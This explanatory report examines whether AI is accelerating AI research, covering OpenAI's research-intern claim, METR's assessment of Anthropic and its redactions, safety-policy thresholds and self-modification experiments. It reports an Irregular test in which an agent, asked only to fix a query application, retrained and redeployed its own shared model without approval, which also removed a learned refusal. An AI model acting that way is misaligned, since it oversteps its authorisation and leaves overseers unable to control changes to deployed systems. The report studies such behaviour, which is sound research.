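According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have AI systems capable of intern-level research by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal by its own measurements.

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it would cover both a system that completes one such task in ten and a system that completes nine in ten.

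OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Because this figure covers only successful tasks, agents completed an even smaller share of all tasks alone. If they had succeeded at 60 out of 100 tasks, for instance, they would have done fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for such help.

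A follow-up with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, also called OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents succeed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate improved rapidly, doubling for the shorter tasks and nearly tripling for the longer ones in seven months. But in October, a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks that take several days are presumably harder. The claim that the system *can* do such tasks may well be true, but a researcher could not yet count on it to finish one.

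The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A laboratory needs all three, so success at monitoring can't make up for failure at the others.

For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This could overstate the success rates, because unclear sessions seem more likely to be failures, since a success usually leaves some sign of it. If 40 of 100 sessions succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%.

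### Heavy use is not the same as progress

OpenAI also published figures on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 by October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000 over the same period.

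These figures show that agents have become part of everyday research at OpenAI. But they measure effort, so eight hours of an agent's work count the same whether it succeeds or fails. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. Researchers don't pay these prices themselves, so we can't infer from the amounts what the work was worth to them.

In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Both are scarce in an AI laboratory, so the answers suggest that researchers value the agents highly, although the choice was hypothetical.

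The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of research output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Having more agents can help researchers set up more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, which can let them run more. The data don't separate the two effects.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small part of the text its agents produced, although a planning decision that takes only a few sentences can matter more than a week of programming.

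OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, which the intern does not do. OpenAI says the researcher would work under human supervision, so even meeting this goal would not produce a laboratory that runs without people.

### How far up the five levels?

The claims support different levels of self-improvement, and each leaves a gap below the next one.

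| Claim | Level it supports | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Writing code | Evidence that people get the same results sooner |
| Staff estimate that they produce four times as much | Speeding up researchers, by their own estimate | Agents that complete most of a project |
| Training code runs 52 times as fast | Speeding up researchers, on one narrow task | The same ability on work without a fixed score |
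| OpenAI has a research intern | Speeding up researchers, and leading some short projects | Reliable work on longer projects |
| Claude "leads" 26% of the work | Leading under supervision, for part of the research | Every step from idea to finished model, without people |
| OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 | Leading under supervision, as a forecast | A system that does not depend on supervision |

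The 26% needs careful interpretation because Epoch AI's scale rates individual tasks, many much smaller than a project. The agents in the April study of weak supervisors led a whole project, but only one, and it had a clear score. Neither company claims to have reached the fourth or fifth level.

OpenAI grades self-improvement separately in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy under which it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold is based on the effect on research, which roughly means speeding up researchers. An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, but thousands of tireless interns could have a larger effect than one engineer.

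"Critical" means fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. It also qualifies if it brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

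To apply the second test, OpenAI would have to know how fast its models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI rather than from more chips and staff. Counts of code, agents and completed tasks can't measure either. Anthropic has the same difficulty. METR, an outside group, tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in November that AI was speeding up the research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

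## Is AI measurably speeding up AI research?

METR concluded in a November 2026 assessment that AI development at Anthropic had very probably sped up, and that AI was probably the main reason. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. The evidence for the speedup is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it.

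### What METR could see

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, and the interviews left out some topics.

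The most recent evidence comes from three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on missing material.

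Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how the withheld evidence fits together.

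Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR team can publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. McCandlish says the November assessment was separate from this arrangement.

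### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built its index to compare models across many different tests. A single test is a poor measure of long-term progress, because weak models fail almost all of it and strong ones soon pass almost all of it. The index uses all the available scores together to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In its basic form, the expected score is:

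expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would be expected to score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, one at 170 would score 88%, and one at 180 would score 95%. The first ten-point increase on the index adds 23 percentage points to the test score, while the third adds only 7. The index corrects for this, so progress on it does not have to slow down just because models are close to the maximum score on a test.

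METR estimated how many points a year Anthropic's models gained on this index before and after October 2025. Its acceleration factor of 1.9 is the later rate divided by the earlier one. According to the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the later rate on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, says Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

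"Two years of progress in one" therefore means two years' worth of index points. A ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given test by the same factor (about 2.7 in the example above), but it doesn't always take the same amount of research or make a model more useful by the same amount. If points have become easier to gain at the top of the scale, part of the acceleration comes from the scale.

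### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around its estimate of 1.9. This interval covers the statistical uncertainty in one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic would have made only about thirteen months of progress in the past twelve.

The choice of models makes a large difference. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, just below the confidence interval for Anthropic alone. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

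If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is too high. For example, if Anthropic's true earlier rate was 21 points a year instead of 15, a current rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. If the second explanation is right, the industry-wide figure is less reliable, because some of the other developers' gains came from preparing for the tests. Scores on new tests that no developer could have prepared for would help decide between the two explanations.

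A single very good model can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds another 8. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. The next year it would rise 15 points again.

This matters because Claude Mythos Preview was a big step up. thezvi says the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a one-off jump and progress has otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that view much harder to defend, because they kept improving at the faster pace. dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. That would mean Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

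All these estimates are biased towards tasks that a computer can grade. METR acknowledges that the acceleration may be weaker on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and score. It also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

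Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment settled on a speed-up factor of about 2, though they disagreed among themselves. METR had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as it advances and progress has depended on ever more computing power. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

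### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Companies have long improved their models by increasing training compute, the computing power used to train them. This is the obvious alternative explanation for faster progress, but it works only if compute also began growing faster. If compute had been tripling every year and each tripling added 15 index points, Anthropic would have had to increase it about eightfold every year to gain 29 points a year from compute alone.

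METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. This is one of its firmest conclusions, but the acceleration could still have come from Anthropic hiring more researchers, finding better ideas or using more computing power for experiments.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It had ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, staff had told it that AI was making them much faster, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. However, the same answers might also have been consistent with a smaller effect. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't reconstruct how METR got from this evidence to 80%.

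METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% figure therefore applies to October 2026, while the factor of 1.9 applies to the whole year.

The assessment's most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

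A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If 55% of the work that determines progress became 12 times as fast and the other 45% stayed the same, the whole would take about half as long. The remaining work might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which results to trust. This is another case of Amdahl's law. The company's gain also depends on how much of the work sped up, so the twelvefold figure alone is a poor guide to its pace. If only 20% of the work had sped up that much, the company would be about 1.2 times as fast overall.

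METR has also collected estimates from outside Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* describes an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, who put the median increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubted that the increase was even that large. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa instead started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before. METR's *Notes* summarises his conclusion that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone would make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. His estimate doesn't rely on people's own sense of their productivity, but it still concerns individuals, so it can't establish how fast Anthropic's models improve.

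### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

How much AI contributes to AI progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 version included a threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The threshold was two years of growth in one year, based on the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that this much growth would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

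In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a factor of 2 as its benchmark and reported that AI was making research considerably faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR's figures allow an estimate of how close AI's contribution comes to that factor. An acceleration of 1.9 means progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

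| | Total acceleration | Extra progress | Due to AI (80%) | Acceleration from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 1.5x | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.4x |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.7x |
| High end of the interval | 2.8x | 1.8 | 1.44 | 2.4x |

On the main estimate, AI's contribution is below 2x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would reach 2x only if the total were at least 2.25x, which is well within METR's interval. The table also keeps that share fixed at 80%, although METR is very uncertain about it. If AI's share were only 60%, the main estimate of its contribution would fall to about 1.5x.

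Whether AI has doubled the speed of research could depend on the starting point, and Anthropic and METR use different ones. Anthropic's August statement was about whether work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the present with a period when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. If AI was already making research 20% faster then, a further 1.72-fold gain would make it about 2.06 times as fast as research without AI.

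The 2025 wording raises a different problem because it refers to growth in effective computing power and uses 2018–2024 as its reference period, while METR measured index points against March 2024 to October 2025. To convert one into the other, Anthropic would need to know how many index points a given increase in effective computing power produced in each period. The main estimate is so close to 2 that the choice of reference period could determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

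### The dispute over the risk reports

METR and Anthropic had been arguing over this part of Anthropic's risk reports since the spring. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in May and found it inadequate. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised it for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

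METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 had since shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. But the objection about acceleration proved important, because METR concluded six months later that development had roughly doubled in speed while people were still doing much of the research.

In its next risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company was less confident in this rating because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish between its strongest models. It could no longer rely on a model failing those tests, so the overall rate of progress became more important as evidence.

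METR also saw a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa describes its central estimate of the acceleration as just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

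Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its central estimate was below 2 and it thought that estimate was probably too high. But readers could not tell from the wording how close the estimate was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

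METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which it considered "plausible". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risks become high.

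Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Its estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore shows how much the estimate depends on a few recent models, and is not evidence that Anthropic had used a more favourable method.

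After reading the assessment, which she described as her colleagues' work, alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it "looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". Her claim is stronger than the "plausible" in METR's official review, and it also concerns a later date. The review was about the July models, while the assessment covered progress up to October.

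McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but promised the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To settle the dispute, that analysis would have to specify the reference period and separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

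### Do other measurements show the same thing?

Data from outside Anthropic are less dramatic. METR's own factor of 1.4 for all developers is the closest comparison, because it also comes from a capability index. On 20 November METR published a separate update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast but getting harder to measure. This doesn't by itself show that AI is causing the improvement, or that the rate of improvement is increasing.

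Counting discoveries would be a more direct test, because discoveries are what research produces. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace had increased since language models arrived. Using such records doesn't require a company's cooperation, but they lag behind the technology because researchers need time to use a new model, check their findings and publish them. The August study was also too early to capture the effects of Models 3 and 4, which Anthropic had not yet finished or had only just finished training.

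The strongest challenge comes from the writer Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress because they need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's figures for tasks that its agents attempted inside the company. He finds that the length of task agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research.

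OpenAI's figures can support both Naam's conclusion and a much more impressive one. For both March and October, OpenAI published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and tasks of four to eight hours. An S-shaped curve through each month's two points gives a rough estimate of its agents' success rates at other task lengths. By this estimate, the task length at which they succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, but the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

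The estimates in minutes are unreliable because they extend a curve well beyond the two points that define it. But they show how agents could become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would help a researcher who can check several attempts and keep the best, but not someone who needs an agent dependable enough to leave alone.

Naam's evidence therefore weakens forecasts of full automation more than it weakens METR's estimate for Anthropic. His evidence concerns OpenAI, and he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures. It also measures how well agents perform tasks, not how quickly the next model improves. Agents that fail often can still speed up research if people can catch the failures with little effort. But Naam's point about messy work applies directly to the AECI, and METR lists the same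 weakness among its caveats.

### What people still do

METR's estimate could be correct even if AI does no important research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them. McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Of the five levels of self-improvement, a doubling of the pace strongly supports "speeding up researchers", but it does not show that Anthropic's models can build a successor without people.

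The 80% is an estimate of how much of the *extra* progress would disappear without AI's contribution, not a claim that AI does 80% of the research. If the researchers left and the agents stayed, progress might slow almost to zero, because the rest of the work still depends on people's contributions. thezvi quotes METR as finding "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

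## Has a model improved itself or another model without being told to?

The closest case is a controlled test in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026. An agent was told to fix a faulty application. It retrained and replaced the language model behind the application, which was also the model the agent ran on, although nobody had told it to train anything. In the other experiments published in 2026, people told a model to make the improvement. The gains were often real, but few of the experiments tested whether the improved system was better at making the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires.

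### A repair that changed the agent's own model

Irregular, the security company behind several of the hacking exercises that led to real break-ins, used the same open-weight model in two systems. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the company had invented. The application initially scored 0% on a held-out set of queries.

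The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and put the new version into service. Any later copy of the agent would also run on the retrained model. The agent could instead have changed the software around the model, for instance by adding a description of kelp to the application's instructions.

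As in the break-ins, a person chose the task and the agent chose how to do it. It is harder to tell whether the agent had permission, because it had access to the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), training tools and the system for deploying a new version, but its instructions left open whether it should use them. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it can each be legitimate engineering, but together they can cause lasting changes that nobody separately approved.

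The agents' surroundings also strongly influenced whether they proposed fine-tuning. They proposed it more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The test is therefore stronger evidence that agents will think of retraining a model than that they can do it reliably. It also provides little evidence of how often this would happen at work, since many companies use models that run on a developer's servers, where a customer's agent cannot access the weights.

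The company's own term, "self-modification", describes the result well. "Self-improvement" overstates it, because training on an invented query language presumably doesn't make a model better at programming, let alone at training other models. The retraining could also do damage. In the experiments, it removed a refusal the model had learned, and a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source. If a company used one model for a query tool, a customer chatbot and a coding agent, retraining it to fix the query tool could change how all three behave.

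### A model that edited its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which the model was told to improve itself. The researchers used the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training normally adjusts a model's weights through a long series of small automatic corrections. The researchers blocked that method, so the model had to write code that changed particular weights to values it had chosen. It could run itself up to 20 times in a session to see whether a change helped.

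The model had to fix a fault that kept many of its answers from ending. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In one early session with a short limit, 80.5% of its practice answers reached the limit before finishing, although 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished with its activity on 20 that didn't, and found a pattern that distinguished them. It then weakened that pattern by 5% in one of its 64 layers.

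Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3% after this edit. An edit with no effect would produce a gain like that by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence that this one helped is modest.

Fan and colleagues then had a program test each edit on practice problems that the model could not see, before the model decided whether to submit it. In the eight sessions they report under this rule, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 held-out problems. The model answered each problem eight times, so the edit produced about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. Fan and colleagues calculate a probability below 1 in 100,000 that a gain this large would occur by chance. Even after allowing for the choice of the best of eight sessions, the probability would be below 1 in 12,000. The edit simply added 0.5 to one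 kind of setting in every layer of a certain type.

Each of the eight consecutive sessions started from the model's original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The three edits were therefore separate attempts, with gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the same starting model. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which could wrongly suggest that the model kept building on its own progress. Three different gains in random order would be in rising order one time in six. The paper leaves the next experiment, in which an edited model edits itself again, to future work.

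The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November. The article also reports two earlier sessions that submitted nothing. Fan and colleagues open with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience. The article supplies the rest of the quotation, "but this of course does not get us very far."

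### Does the ability grow with size?

Fan and colleagues conclude that self-editing "emerges with scale", because three smaller Qwen3.5 models failed at it. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to themselves and could no longer solve the problems. The 9-billion-weight model submitted its edit anyway, and its held-out accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

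The comparison is based on very few sessions. The paper describes one session for each of the three smaller models on its own weights, and none of them improved itself. The largest model also produced nothing usable in its first session. It succeeded only after the researchers shortened the answers, which left time for more tests. The largest model did recognise that its first edit had failed and withdrew it, which the 9-billion-parameter model did not do. That is some evidence of a difference in ability, but measuring it would take many more sessions at each size.

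The researchers also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of weights in one layer with strong noise, after which the copy solved none of the held-out problems. The model's only information was that some values were corrupt. It found the faulty part by looking for weights that were far too large, then capped them. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model.

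The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written maths problems. Across six image benchmarks, the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy, so the repair was probably not fitted narrowly to the practice problems. But the paper's comparison with a broken robot that fixes itself is misleading, because an undamaged model did all the reasoning and repaired a broken copy.

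### Astra edits a much smaller model

The idea for the Qwen experiment came from a blog post of 2 November by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that 85 of the model's first 96 test answers hit the length limit. Astra traced the loops behind these overlong answers to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

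| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers cut off at the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Astra had practised on maths problems from separate training sets, so the gain was on tests it had not seen. The rise on IFEval is especially useful evidence because IFEval tests instruction following, which is a different kind of task from maths.

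In a second experiment, Astra edited Google's Gemma 3 270M, which is also a small model but rarely gets stuck in loops. The best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The MIT team concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but can't necessarily create new ones, IT之家 reports.

The same probably applies to the larger Qwen model that edited itself, since its best edit also reduced the number of unfinished answers. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 problems but gets stuck in a loop on 50 of those 60, so it scores 10. An edit that stops every loop raises its score to 60, a sixfold gain, but leaves no loops for later edits to fix. A large first gain from removing a fault is therefore weak evidence that later rounds would also produce large gains.

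Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who did not take part, told the paper that Astra could probably edit them only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same. If he is right, Astra applied a known technique with great skill, which is valuable but different from discovering how to improve models.

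The experiment did not improve Astra. A self-improvement loop would require the edited model to make edits in turn, and a model with 0.8 billion weights is too small to work on Astra.

### Systems that build on their own changes

Some earlier systems do carry improvements forward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It generates variants of that code, tests them and archives the successful ones, from which it makes further variants. Its namesake, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, would instead change its code only after proving that the change was useful.

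The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* explains why this worked for programming. An agent that gets better at programming also writes better changes to its own code, so each gain can help produce the next. But getting better at judging scientific papers does not make an agent a better programmer. Outside coding, the original system scored close to zero unless people adjusted it. The mechanism that generated its instructions for improving also stayed fixed.

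Researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions put that mechanism inside the program the agent can edit. Their "hyperagents" can therefore change how they look for improvements as well as how they do a task. The agents' scores rose from 0.0 to 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over 100 rounds of training, the hyperagents kept improving while versions without self-improvement levelled off.

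That comparison is the best evidence among these experiments that changes to the improver mattered. The size of the gains is less informative, because the system began with a very simple agent. An existing hand-built method scored 0.630 on the paper-review task, and the system beat it by 0.080. On a coding benchmark, the hyperagents scored 0.267, about the same as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

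Both systems rewrite the harness around a language model but don't change its weights. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, warn that a frozen model may limit how much such systems can improve, because the same model keeps proposing the changes.

SEAL, another forerunner, does change the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and choose the training settings. An ordinary training program then updated the model's weights. The model filled in a template that people had designed. Cheong and colleagues let a model with 8 billion weights design the template too. When it could consult a record of its earlier templates, its templates did better than the weaker of two human designs and nearly as well as the stronger one. They tested a single round of improvement.

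The Chinese company MiniMax claims a much longer run. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes an experiment in which M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's coding performance. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal evaluations, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The total also doesn't show whether later rounds added more than earlier ones, as they would if the improvement were accelerating.

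### Can agents do a whole research project?

Editing a harness or fixing a loop is a small part of building a new model. Someone also has to decide what is worth trying and judge whether the result means anything.

Agents have done well on projects scored by a fixed measure, as Claude did in Anthropic's April study of weak supervisors. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, repeatedly generates ideas about model designs, training data and learning methods, tests them and analyzes the results. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that ASI-Evolve's changes to one component, the attention mechanism, raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design.

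The figures compare the size of two gains, not the time they took, although New Atlas calls this "nearly three times faster at improving itself". ASI-Evolve also improved a component for language models, which is different from improving itself. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said people always supply the purpose of the experiments and the core ideas, and compared the system to an efficient collaborator. MiniMax similarly says that in its own laboratory, M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of the workflow and researchers step in for critical decisions.

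The results have been worse when experts judged the research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge rival work harshly. Still, they knew the questions well and could reject a result for reasons that an automatic score would miss. Agents would need to meet this kind of standard too if they were to design a successor without people.

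### One improvement or a recursive one?

Whether an improvement is recursive depends on what makes the next change.

| Experiment | Did people ask for an improvement to an AI system? | What changed | What would make the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repairing the kelp application | Only to the application | Weights of the shared model | A new copy of the agent, running on the retrained model |
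| 27-billion-weight Qwen editing itself | Yes | Weights of a copy | The original model again |
| Astra editing a small Qwen model | Yes | Weights of the small model | Astra, unchanged |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | The agent's code | The changed agent, with a fixed improvement mechanism |
| Hyperagents | Yes | The agent's code, including its improvement mechanism | The changed agent, with its changed mechanism |

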